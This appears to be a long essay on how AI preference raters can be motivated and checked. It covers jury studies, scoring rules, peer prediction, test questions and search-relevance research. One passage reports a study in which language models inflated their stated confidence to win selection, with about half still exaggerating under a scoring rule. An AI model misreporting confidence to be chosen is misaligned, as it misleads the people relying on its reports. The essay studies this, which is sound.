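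Because the same people expected both kinds of check, the experiment can't show which one made them more careful. A developer can check a rater's process on the same day, for example by asking which line of the product table the rater relied on. Checking the outcome takes longer and can punish good judgement, since someone who follows sensible advice about savings may still lose money. But a rater can give a tidy explanation for preferring a reply that turns out to be useless, and only checking the outcome would reveal the mistake.

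Like a bonus, the expected comparison gave Kruglanski and Freund's participants a motive but no new facts about the candidate.

### Real jurors and volunteers

Two prominent research programmes in Britain reached opposing conclusions about whether jurors believe rape myths, which are false beliefs such as that a victim will always fight back (Ross, 2024, *Mock juries, real trials*). Their dispute shows how easily other differences between real and mock jurors can look like an effect of consequences.

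A review of mock-jury research, on which the Scottish Government relied, found overwhelming evidence that rape myths affect jurors' decisions. Of 28 studies on whether people who accept these myths are more reluctant to convict, 25 found a statistically significant link. However, as *Mock Juries, Real Trials* points out, only two of the 28 included any deliberation, and most didn't re-enact a trial.

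Cheryl Thomas of University College London instead surveyed 771 people who had just finished jury service in England and Wales. According to Irish Legal News' *New research finds jurors do not subscribe to rape myths*, the vast majority rejected the ideas that rape must leave bruises and that a woman who goes out alone at night invites it. Thomas also found that 87% of 1,175 jurors would have opted out if jury service had been voluntary, and argued that mock-trial volunteers therefore differ from real jurors.

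Daly, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Myths about myths?*, objected that Thomas's questions were ambiguous and that the distinction between "real" jurors and other participants was false. They also argued that rejecting a myth in the abstract is different from not applying it to a particular case. Similarly, a rater might agree that confidence is no sign of truth and still prefer the confident reply about the televisions.

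Neither side of this dispute tested the effect of consequences. Thomas's jurors had decided real cases, but nothing depended on their survey answers. Unlike mock jurors, they had also been summoned instead of volunteering, and had just sat through a trial with instructions from a judge. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

Different groups of people can judge the same case very differently even when nobody has anything at stake. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2023) gave the same case to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students, varying how sympathetic a party was and what the law said. The judges' decisions depended on sympathy but not on the law, and the reverse was true of the students. If the judges had been deciding real cases and the students imaginary ones, a researcher could easily have concluded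 that consequences make people ignore the law. Bornstein's earlier review of twenty years of mock-jury research is more reassuring, as it found little difference between students and other adults.

Raters are more like Thomas's volunteers than like jurors, because they applied for the work and passed a screening test. So when raters and users disagree about a reply, a developer shouldn't assume it's because users have a stake in the answer.

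### Experiments that courts could allow

*Mock Juries, Real Trials* proposes returning to Diamond and Zeisel's method of having extra juries watch real trials, and then recording their deliberations. Researchers at Oxford did this at thirty trials in the early 1970s, and others have since done it in Korea. Ross wants such juries mainly because invented cases are unrealistic, but they are also suited to studying the effect of consequences. The extra jurors see the same witnesses as the real ones, so both groups have the same information. If both also come from the same pool of summoned citizens, the main remaining difference is whether their verdict counts.

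Measuring that difference would take many trials, because each trial produces only one real verdict and any two juries may disagree by chance. Researchers still couldn't listen to the real jury deliberate, so they would learn whether consequences changed the verdict but not how.

Stillwell suggests the reverse, a "placebo trial" in which the jurors believe the case is real, while the defendant, the lawyers and the judge know it isn't. The prosecution would always leave one element of the crime unproved, so these trials, unlike ordinary ones, would have a right answer, which is acquittal. Researchers could then change one thing at a time, such as the judge's instructions or a bonus for a correct verdict, and see whether fewer juries convict. The trials would be very expensive, since Stillwell expects each variable to need hundreds of them, and citizens who gave up days for a fake trial might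 lose faith in the courts.

If acquittal is always correct, the design also can't distinguish a change that makes juries more lenient from one that makes them more accurate. A jury that ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone would get a perfect score. To tell the difference, researchers would need some placebo trials with conclusive proof of guilt. Developers who slip test pairs with known answers into a rater's work should take the same precaution. If the confident reply in those pairs is always false, raters can pass by marking down confidence without checking anything.

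### From the jury room to the rating screen

Bornstein and McCabe also considered telling real jurors that their verdict wouldn't count and then carrying it out anyway, but dismissed the idea as blatantly unethical. A rater like Katya is in roughly the same position as those jurors would have been, because her labels could count without her knowing it.

Raters lack a juror's knowledge that the decision counts. They also seldom take an oath or see the person their choice affects, and they usually judge alone. Deliberation seems to correct some errors. One analysis that Bornstein and McCabe cite estimates that deliberation overturns the initial majority in about one trial in ten. In a realistic Scottish mock-jury study, some jurors voiced rape myths during the discussion, and others often challenged those myths. When several raters vote without talking to each other, none of them can point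 out to the others that the television's specifications contradict the popular reply.

This makes it hard to apply the jury studies to raters, whether or not the studies found a difference. If real jurors do judge more carefully, the cause may be the courtroom or the discussion, and a developer can't reproduce either by telling raters that their labels matter. Kerr and colleagues found no difference, but that isn't very reassuring, because their mock jurors had up to 45 minutes to argue about a single case. As MacCoun points out, researchers also rarely know whether a defendant was guilty, so even a clear difference between real and mock jurors wouldn't show which group was right.

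An AI company could run a better experiment than any court could, without deceiving anyone. As in the test of expressive choice, it would tell some raters that their choice decides which reply a user gets, and tell others that they are only practising. Wilson and Donnerstein's result suggests that the two groups may weigh tone, length and accuracy differently even if they are right equally often.

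## Paying raters to report truthfully

Raters who know that their choices count may still answer carelessly, or say whatever they think the reviewer likes. Economists have designed payment rules, called incentive-compatible, under which an honest answer earns the most.

### Prices and forecasts

The best-known rule for eliciting truthful prices is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, published in 1964. A participant states the most they would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If that price is lower than theirs, they buy the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise they don't buy it.

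Suppose the mug is worth $6 to the participant. Stating $8 changes the outcome only if the drawn price falls between $6 and $8, and then the participant overpays. Stating $4 changes the outcome only if the price falls between $4 and $6, and then the participant misses a bargain. The best answer is $6, because the stated price decides whether the participant buys but not what they pay.

A company could use this rule to learn what a reply is worth to the asker. A rater has no use for the reply, so it makes more sense to ask the rater for a probability, such as the chance that the reply about the televisions is true. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a rater who states the probability *q* receives one dollar minus the squared error. That is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the reply is true and 1 − *q*² if it is false. A rater who believes *p* and states *q* expects

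$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-q^2] = 1 - p(1-p) - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is the amount a rater expects to lose by misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A rater who believes 70% expects to earn 79 cents by reporting 70% and 70 cents by reporting 100%.

The rule also rewards raters for checking the answer. If the rater can open the table of features with one click, they can learn the answer and collect the full dollar, 21 cents more than the expected payment for honestly reporting 70%. Without the table, honestly reporting 70% is the best they can do.

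### When people see the formula

People who dislike risk may move their reported probabilities towards 50%, because that makes their payment vary less. The binarized scoring rule is designed to prevent this by paying them in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. In theory, anyone who wants the prize should then report truthfully.

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this with about 60 Pittsburgh students per group. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it had picked red, such as 8 in 10. Students had the best chance of winning $8 if they simply repeated that number. The researchers told all the students that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the chance of winning for each possible answer.

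Students who saw those figures gave a wrong number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who didn't. Their errors tended to be towards 50%. Someone who says 70% when the true chance of red is 80% lowers their chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Their overall chance falls from 84% to 83%, but the trade looks attractive because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. A calculator that worked out the overall chance lowered the error rate only to 32.5%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* re-analysed the data and also found that errors tended towards 50%.

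Other rules have similar trouble. Danz and colleagues cite an experiment by Holt and Smith in which people had only to repeat a probability of 50%. Under three payment rules, including a version of Becker–DeGroot–Marschak for probabilities, they got it wrong between 20% and 33% of the time. Older studies did find that incentive-compatible payments produce better reports than other payments or none. But when Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such rules online with simply asking people, the theoretical advantages did not always produce better data, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

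A developer could therefore use a scoring rule, tell raters that honest answers earn the most, and give the formula only on request. Only one of the 60 students who hadn't seen the figures asked for the details. The approach requires raters to trust whoever pays them, which may be difficult for workers who don't know who "the client" is.

### Paying for agreement

These scoring rules need an answer that someone can check, and many preference labels have none. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why the obvious substitute, paying raters for agreeing with each other, fails. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product gives 85% of its users a good experience, and a poor one gives 45%. Someone who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably poor, but the next user still has a 54% chance of a good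 experience. If that person is paid for matching the next user's rating, they should say "good". Similarly, a rater who spots the false television reply may expect most others to miss it, and would earn more by approving it.

Miller and colleagues proposed peer prediction instead. The company treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say, and scores the forecast. In the example, a report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the other rater will say "good" with probability 54%, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71%. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual report. After a bad experience, the honest report has an expected score of

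$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

and the false one

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$$

so honesty does better. The company can add a constant to make the payments positive, and raters never have to do the calculation themselves.

The company must know these probabilities, though, and raters must agree on them and expect each other to be honest. If everyone always says "good", each rater scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. Honest raters average about −0.63, so they would all earn more by saying "good" regardless of their own experience.

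Later schemes guard against this by using several items. They reward a rater for agreeing with a colleague about the same item and penalize agreement across different items. Raters who always say "good" agree in both cases, so they earn nothing. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two answers, in a method they called correlated agreement. In equilibrium, when no rater can gain by changing strategy alone, no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and answering without looking at the item pays less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the company needs to know only which answers tend to occur together, not how often. It can estimate this from many reports.

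These schemes treat the items as interchangeable, which comparisons are not. If reply A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use this pattern to set the payment. Suppose one rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. Write each answer as *s* = 1 if the rater prefers the reply named first, and −1 if not. The first rater receives

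$$s_1 s_2 - s_1 s_3$$

A rater who honestly prefers A to B has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak. So the second rater will probably prefer C to B, which earns the first rater a bonus, and the third will probably not prefer C to A, which spares the first rater a penalty.

Honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more, though everyone reversing their answers pays the same. The proof assumes that the replies look equally promising beforehand and that raters hold the same beliefs about how people's preferences vary. Chen and colleagues tested the payments on existing data about sushi preferences and music listening. The data did not fit the assumptions perfectly, but honest answers still did better than misreports.

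### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. With equal weight on the two parts, someone who gives answer *k* scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

Here *x̄* is the actual share of people giving an answer, *ȳ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *y* is the person's own prediction. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions and has a maximum of zero.

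Suppose 30 of 100 raters have opened the table of features. They choose the truthful television reply and correctly predict that 30% will do so. The other 70 choose the false reply and predict that only 5% will choose the truthful one. The geometric mean of the predictions for the truthful reply is 8.6%, so the 30 who chose it score ln(0.30/0.086), or about 1.25. A payment for agreement would have favoured the 70, but here they score −0.21 for their answer and lose another 0.32 for their poor prediction.

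Raters can expect to score best under this rule by answering honestly, because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Each person therefore expects their own answer to be more common than others will predict. This is guaranteed to work only with many respondents who start from the same beliefs about how opinions vary. A surprisingly common answer can also be false, so thirty raters who shared a misconception and knew they were in the minority would score as well as if they were right.

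### Peer payments with real people

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction with more than 3,000 online workers. In small groups, players imagined that they had each secretly received a sweet from the same house, which gave out two kinds in unknown proportions. Each player then claimed to have one kind or the other, and earned a bonus of between 10 cents and $1.50 that depended on how their claim compared with the other players' claims. Under one payment rule, honest players could expect 91 cents, while players who all named the same sweet every time could earn $1.50.

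When naming the same sweet paid more than honesty, most players learned to do it. When the rules made this unstable or less profitable, players stopped coordinating in that way but still didn't report honestly. Most people who played without peer prediction told the truth.

The experiment probably makes coordination look easier than it would be for raters, because players could see a summary of earlier claims. But raters don't need to see each other's labels to settle on a rule such as "choose the longer reply". Telling the truth about a sweet also takes no effort, whereas raters have to read the replies. Those who would otherwise skip the reading might still work harder under a peer payment than under a flat fee.

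Gao and colleagues describe a more encouraging test of the Bayesian truth serum, in which John and colleagues (2012) asked psychologists about questionable research practices. The truth serum group admitted to more of these practices than a control group did, which suggests more honesty, although nobody could check the answers. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms of this kind and found little evidence from real people, and most of it was weak. Lehmann suggests that simple, intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and use.

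### Test questions and contracts

The simplest method, already used in data work, is to hide some pairs with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that these pairs should have near-certain answers and look like all the others, so that raters can't pick them out and answer only those carefully.

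The theory in *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that raters dislike risk and weigh the expected bonus against the effort. With more test questions, the result slowly approaches what the company could achieve if it observed effort directly. A rater who is sure of passing can relax until the bonus is slightly in doubt. The paper shows that pay proportional to the score closes the gap faster than an all-or-nothing bonus. By the rates it derives, quadrupling the number of test questions removes about three-quarters of the shortfall under proportional pay and a little over half under an all-or-nothing bonus. However, the all-or-nothing bonus gives the company firmer control over how much effort raters choose.

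The work on golden questions also included an experiment with 90 workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. Each worker judged which of two replies was safer in nine pairs, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting two hidden test pairs right. Those who passed were right on 92.2% of the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. When the test pairs instead contained an instruction such as "select Response 2", the figures were closer, at 90.3% and 83.3%.

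The hidden questions therefore seem to identify careful workers somewhat better. The experiment can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because all the workers could earn it. With only two questions, a rater who flips a coin also passes a quarter of the time. The paper recommends using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

It is harder to ensure that the test's answers are correct. In this experiment, a reward model selected the test pairs according to how certain its predictions were. If earlier ratings had trained that model to favour confident replies, a rater who spotted the false television reply could fail the test and lose the bonus. The paper suggests having human experts filter the questions, which helps if the experts check facts.

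Having experts review ordinary labels is expensive. Liu and colleagues calculate that a company would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of the four datasets they examined, because many of the pairs were close calls. They propose showing raters some pairs twice instead. If a rater pays attention to a share η of pairs, and even an attentive rater guesses on a share δ of repeats, the two labels should match with probability

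$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With δ at 10%, a fully attentive rater would match 95% of the time, and one who attends to 80% of pairs would match 86% of the time. These figures assume that careless raters choose at random, but once consistency earns money, they have a reason to follow a fixed rule instead, such as always choosing the longer reply.

### Raters who want to steer the model

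*Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that peer prediction theory usually assumes people care only about their payment and not about how anyone uses their reports. A rater who wants chatbots to take a particular political line might give up a bonus to push them toward it.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even one such rater can do great damage in the worst case. The rater exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about, and so gains influence over the features people do care about. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. But without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can deliver only 1/*k* of the achievable benefit with *k* raters. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one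 particular rater or choose only between two fixed options.

Their remedy estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, without any payments. Suppose five raters would like replies of 50, 80, 100, 150 and 220 words. The average is 120 words, and the rater who wants 220 can raise it to 220 by claiming to want 720. The median stays at 100 words whatever number above 100 that rater claims. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about Francis Galton's weight-guessing competition, in which no entrant could have pulled the median towards a preferred weight by lying.

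The median method works only if raters' preferences are weighted sums of known features, the chatbot can vary those features independently, and each rater labels a wide enough range of replies. Under these conditions, the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater labels more pairs. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) also avoids payments, by adjusting over time how much each worker's feedback counts.

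A median protects against one extreme rater but not against a mistake that most raters share. If three of the five think the false television reply is better, the median rating will be in its favor.

### Sincere and wrong

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who trusts the linesmen. If the referee earns a reward for correct decisions, the best strategy is always to follow the linesmen, even when they are wrong. The paper is about getting AI systems to answer honestly, but the same logic applies to raters. A rater who is rewarded for truth will give the answer they believe is most likely to be true.

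Suppose a fluent reply convinces a rater that there is a 90% chance the television has 8K resolution, when in fact it does not. Under quadratic scoring, the rater expects to earn 91 cents by reporting 90% but receives 19. A larger bonus would not change the answer, because the rater is already reporting what they believe.

Payments based on other raters' answers can make this worse. Suppose all the others judge replies by how confident they sound. They put the false reply A one point above a vague reply C, and C one point above the truthful reply B. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, a rater who prefers A can expect to earn 0.92, while one who has looked up the resolution and prefers B can expect to lose 0.92. Their proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that no rater has better information than the rest. But an employer who wants raters to check facts is hoping for such differences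 in information.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, training them on their best- and worst-scoring answers. Its guarantee also requires that participants either share the same prior beliefs or form a large and diverse pool. Diversity could also help with human raters if some of them know the subject they are rating, such as televisions.

The limit is less strict when the company eventually reveals the truth. A rater who keeps losing money by favoring confident replies can learn to distrust them, and the company can give more work to raters who score well. Under peer payments, raters can't learn this from their pay if they all make the same mistake.

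### Forecasting what happens to the asker

A company can also use scoring rules for events whose outcomes it will learn only later. Miller and colleagues give share prices and the weather as examples. Suppose a shopper received a particular reply and bought a television. A rater could estimate the chance that the shopper will regret the purchase a month later. When the month is up, the company would ask the shopper and pay the rater by the quadratic rule. The company would label the reply with the lower predicted chance of regret as preferred.

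This gives the rater a motive and, over time, information. The false reply may still fool the rater the first time. But after fifty results, the rater may notice that shoppers often regret following replies that name no source, and lower the forecasts for such replies without seeing a table of features.

Raters' motive to read carefully may be weak because outcomes are noisy. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all replies lead to regret 30% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A careful rater who can tell them apart expects 85 cents per forecast, and one who always says 20% expects 84 cents. Careful reading earns one extra cent, compared with 21 cents for looking up the television's resolution. If the company made the payments twenty times as large, careful reading would earn 20 cents more per forecast, but the careless rater's pay would swing by $12 depending on whether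 the shopper was happy. Payment also comes a month later, and Miller and colleagues warn that distant outcomes may not motivate people now.

The company will also see the result of only the reply it sent. Miller and colleagues describe a member of an admissions committee who can veto applicants and so make a negative rating match the outcome every time. If the company never sends a reply that a rater expects to cause regret, the rater can likewise make a negative forecast that nobody can check. The company could avoid this by choosing replies at random for a small share of shoppers and paying only for those forecasts, although some of these shoppers would get the reply that raters thought worse.

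Raters may also care which reply wins. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied this conflict using language models that could get selected by stating high confidence. When only selection counted, they raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a quadratic scoring rule reduced the increase to 0.07, but about half still exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff for selection. People might respond differently, but a rater determined to promote a certain kind of reply could also accept a small loss to do so.

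The company must also choose the outcome carefully. A shopper who never notices that the picture is only 4K won't regret buying the television, so a rater who forecasts regret accurately could still favour the false reply. To prevent this, the company would have to tell shoppers the true resolution before asking whether they regret the purchase.

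## Outside raters compared with the people who asked

Search companies paid people to judge the results of other people's queries long before chatbots existed. To find out whether a change improves its results, a company needs someone to say which pages are relevant to which queries. The people who typed the queries are usually anonymous, so the company hires others to judge relevance in their place.

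*Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) lists four kinds of judge that researchers have used: the person who asked, a specialist in the subject, an information professional, and a "bystander", such as a student. Researchers have used the people who asked least often, because they are the hardest to recruit. Many people who rate chatbots are also bystanders.

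### Swapping one judge for another

In TREC, a series of tests run by the American standards institute NIST, research groups try out their search systems on the same documents. For the main test, the assessor who wrote each topic, a short description of something a person might want to find, also marked documents as relevant or not. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, checked whether it mattered who did the marking. For each of 48 topics, two more assessors judged a sample of the same documents.

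They often disagreed with the topic's author. When Voorhees compared two assessors, the documents that both marked relevant made up less than half of those that at least one of them did. A system's score therefore depended on whose judgements Voorhees used, but the order of the systems hardly changed. The usual measure of this is Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where *S* is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order and *O* the number they put in opposite orders. A slide from NIST gives an average of 0.938, which means that about 97% of pairs kept their order. With 33 systems, there are 528 pairs, and about 16 of them swapped.

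This makes sense if most of the disagreement was level bias or noise, neither of which changes a ranking much over 48 topics. But the topic authors were also paid assessors, so Voorhees may have mostly replaced one outsider's judgments with another's. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues point out in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (2016) that such topics don't necessarily represent anyone's real needs.

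Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared judgments from topic authors who were experts in the task, other experts, and people who were neither. The groups agreed poorly, and the search systems' scores and rankings changed slightly but consistently depending on who judged. The researchers concluded that outsiders may be able to stand in for topic authors, with some caution, but they preferred topic authors.

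Rankings changed much more in a later study by Sakai, Tao and colleagues, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*. The seven researchers wrote 50 topics, such as whether lilies are poisonous to cats, and judged the documents. Five students paid by the hour and five professional labellers then judged the same 10,333 topic-document pairs. The researchers compared rankings of 18 search systems based on each group's judgments, using the 25 topics where everyone saw the documents in the same order. Across four scoring measures, the students' rankings matched the researchers' on the order of 62% to 75% of pairs of systems, and the professionals' matched on 76% to 90%.

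Neither the students nor the professionals had written the topics, so that can't explain the gap between them. The professionals spent 41 seconds on each document, while the students spent 21. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the professionals were more motivated, because they had a reputation to maintain, and more experienced. The study can't separate these two explanations. Its 25 topics were also too few to rank the systems reliably. When the researchers split the topics in half at random, even the topic writers' own rankings from the two halves agreed on only 64% to 71% of pairs.

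Topic authors also made mistakes, perhaps partly because they too can tire after 200 documents. They looked again at 218 documents they had rejected but both outsiders had called relevant, with at least one outsider calling the document highly relevant, and this time accepted 46.8% of them. Knowing why they were looking again may have made them more willing to change their minds, but several said they couldn't explain why they had missed a document.

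### People who had really searched

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid assessors to go through their own Google histories and pick searches they had made for personal reasons. They collected 23,530 queries. An assessor then saw two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if they had typed the query. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors, and nothing on the screen showed whose query it was.

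In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one set worse and counted choosing the better set as correct. Owners were more accurate on average in all five, although in two the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The table shows how many assessors a company would need to establish that one set was better.

| How the two sets differed | Owners needed | Outsiders needed |
|---|---|---|
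| Google's results 12–20 or 42–50, below the same top result | 19 | 24 |
| Top ten in order, or with two pairs of results swapped | 191 | 322 |
| Top ten, or with results 11 and 12 moved near the top | 60 | 60 |
| Lower results in order, or with one worse result inserted | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Results for the full query, or for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 |

These savings come from modest differences in judgement. If *m* is the average score, counting a correct choice as 1, no preference as 0 and a wrong choice as −1, and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, the number needed is about

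$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

Suppose outsiders average 0.10 and owners 0.13, with the same spread. Owners then need only (0.10/0.13)², or 59%, as many judgements.

The experiment separates knowledge from motive unusually well. Everyone judged both their own queries and other people's. The owners' searches were over, so they had nothing to gain from choosing well. They may have found their own queries more interesting, but their main advantage was remembering what they had wanted. That would help most when someone removed a word from the query, as in "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", because the owner knows which words matter.

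However, the researchers treated Google's own ranking as correct, and owners might have recognised results they had seen before. The researchers guarded against this in the experiment with results 12–20 and 42–50, where neither set was Google's usual page, and owners still did better.

In all five comparisons, outsiders also preferred the better set on average, but less strongly, so a larger group of outsiders would have reached the same conclusion. In a sixth experiment, on a real change that Google was considering, outsiders disliked the change, while owners' ratings and measurements of live traffic were close to neutral. Hiring more outsiders in that case would have made Google more confident in a verdict that users didn't share. Google disclosed no details, so this is only one suggestive case.

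### What outsiders can learn about the need

Askers can write down some of what they know about their searches. Wakeling and colleagues asked 20 people at the University of Sheffield to describe two searches each, including the reason for the search and what would make a page relevant. One participant wanted to know what led to the 2008 recession, and specified that pages covering only the events of that period would not be relevant. Other participants then judged pages for some of these searches. They knew less about the subjects than the askers did, were less interested in them and took longer, but their agreement with the askers was high. According to Sakai and colleagues, Kinney and colleagues found that non-experts made better judgements on technical queries when they had statements of intent written by experts.

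A page can also be relevant without being useful, for example because it repeats what the searcher has just read. In *When Does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2016) had outsiders judge relevance while searchers reported how useful each page was and how satisfied they were. Usefulness predicted satisfaction better than relevance did. But outsiders could judge usefulness too, once the researchers showed them more of the search session. A chatbot rater who sees one question without the rest of the conversation lacks similar context.

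The Microsoft study *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) compared outside raters with people judging their own searches. Employees, contractors and members of the public said which results were good or bad for them, at or near the time of the search. Their answers gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result. Closely supervised crowd workers predicted these preferences 19% more accurately than typical crowd workers, Microsoft's staff 24% more accurately, and the language model GPT-4 28% more accurately.

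A judge can do well without needing the results or having anything at stake, as GPT-4 did. But Microsoft had chosen GPT-4's instructions because they produced the best agreement with real searchers. In a separate test on TREC documents, agreement ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across 42 rewordings of the same instructions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and there was no way to tell from the wording which would do well. A company therefore needs at least some judgements from the people who asked to find out which substitute to trust.

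Thomas and colleagues also give an example of a mistake that the same outside assessors would just repeat if asked for more labels. Some people type a site's name into a search engine to get to that site, and assessors who don't realise this won't reward a system for putting it first.

### Systems tuned to one set of judges

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's test in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, using a 2019 collection whose queries are short and have no descriptions. They report an overlap of only 0.15 between the judgements, compared with 0.36 in their summary of Voorhees's work. The rankings of systems were still similar, with a tau of 0.897, which means about 95% of system pairs kept their order.

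The exceptions matter more for AI training. Some modern systems, including some based on large language models, lost much of their advantage under the new judgements. The researchers suspect that years of development on the same collection had fitted systems to the original assessors' opinions. They also scored the human assessors as if the assessors were search systems, and estimated that a score above about 0.81 probably reflects such fitting. The leading systems already scored between 0.78 and 0.80.

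The queries came from a search engine's users, so neither the original assessors nor the new ones had asked them. A system can apparently overfit to one group of outsiders even when nobody trains it directly on their labels. RLHF does train directly on labels, so Voorhees's finding that judges are interchangeable supports preference labels less than it first appears to. That finding concerns the ranking of finished systems, whereas training can push a chatbot toward the replies on which raters and askers disagree.

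### Where judgements of AI answers diverge

The evidence on chatbots is less direct, because researchers have mostly compared outsiders with each other or tested what users' complaints add. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), pairs of human judges agreed 94% of the time on answers to ordinary prompts, but only 40% of the time on answers to versions personalised for a particular user, which is no better than chance. The personalised set was small and the figure varied widely. The study suggests that answers to personalised prompts are harder to judge because outsiders have to read longer answers, keep track of more of the user's requirements, and adopt preferences they may not share.

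Askers don't always make the same choice twice, which limits how well anyone can predict their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers and picked the one they would prefer to receive. Ten of them repeated the task three days later and picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

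Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it with probability *a*, making independent mistakes. Two reports then match with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when *a* is 0.8. An outsider who knew these people's stable preferences perfectly would still disagree with a fifth of their labels. So if a company finds that raters match users 70% of the time, it should check how often users match themselves before blaming the raters.

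Users' complaints contain information that a judge may not be able to recover. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models rewrite answers that users had objected to, with and without seeing the objection. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

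Another language model, which was given the user's question but not the objection, then judged the two rewrites. When only the rewrite based on the objection had fixed the problem, the judge chose it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Some of the other cases may have been ties.

These figures depend on a model's decision about whether the problem was fixed, and human checkers agreed with that decision only slightly more than chance would predict. The researchers also ran a cleaner test in which they planted the faults themselves. One fault removed the condition from an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database, so that it would delete every account. People mostly confirmed the model's decisions about these faults. The judge still preferred the corrected answer in only 55% of the relevant cases for the large model, but in 81% for the small one.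 A judge that doesn't see the user's objection can therefore miss a serious fault, although how often this happens depends on the answers.

Training on such objections has had mixed results. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that it improved scores on one benchmark, MTBench, but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that evaluations of this kind can hide the benefit because the judge doesn't recognise the correction. That could explain some of the disappointing results, but a complaint can also be a poor guide to what other users want. In their data, a model classed only 48% of complaints as relevant to other people asking the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, the objection reflects their own diet, and an outside rater who liked the original recipe wasn't wrong.

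### The case for detachment

A stake can distort judgement even when people have all the facts and a reason to be accurate. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe experiments based on a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Participants played the injured plaintiff or the defendant, read the same documents, and could earn a bonus by accurately predicting what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs still predicted about $14,500 more than the defendants did, in a case where the plaintiff had asked for $100,000.

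In another experiment, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the documents, and others learned afterwards. Pairs who knew beforehand failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for pairs who found out later. Knowing their side seems to have changed how participants read the evidence, and the same might happen to a shopper who has already chosen a television. An accuracy bonus might not correct this bias, since it didn't in the lawsuit.

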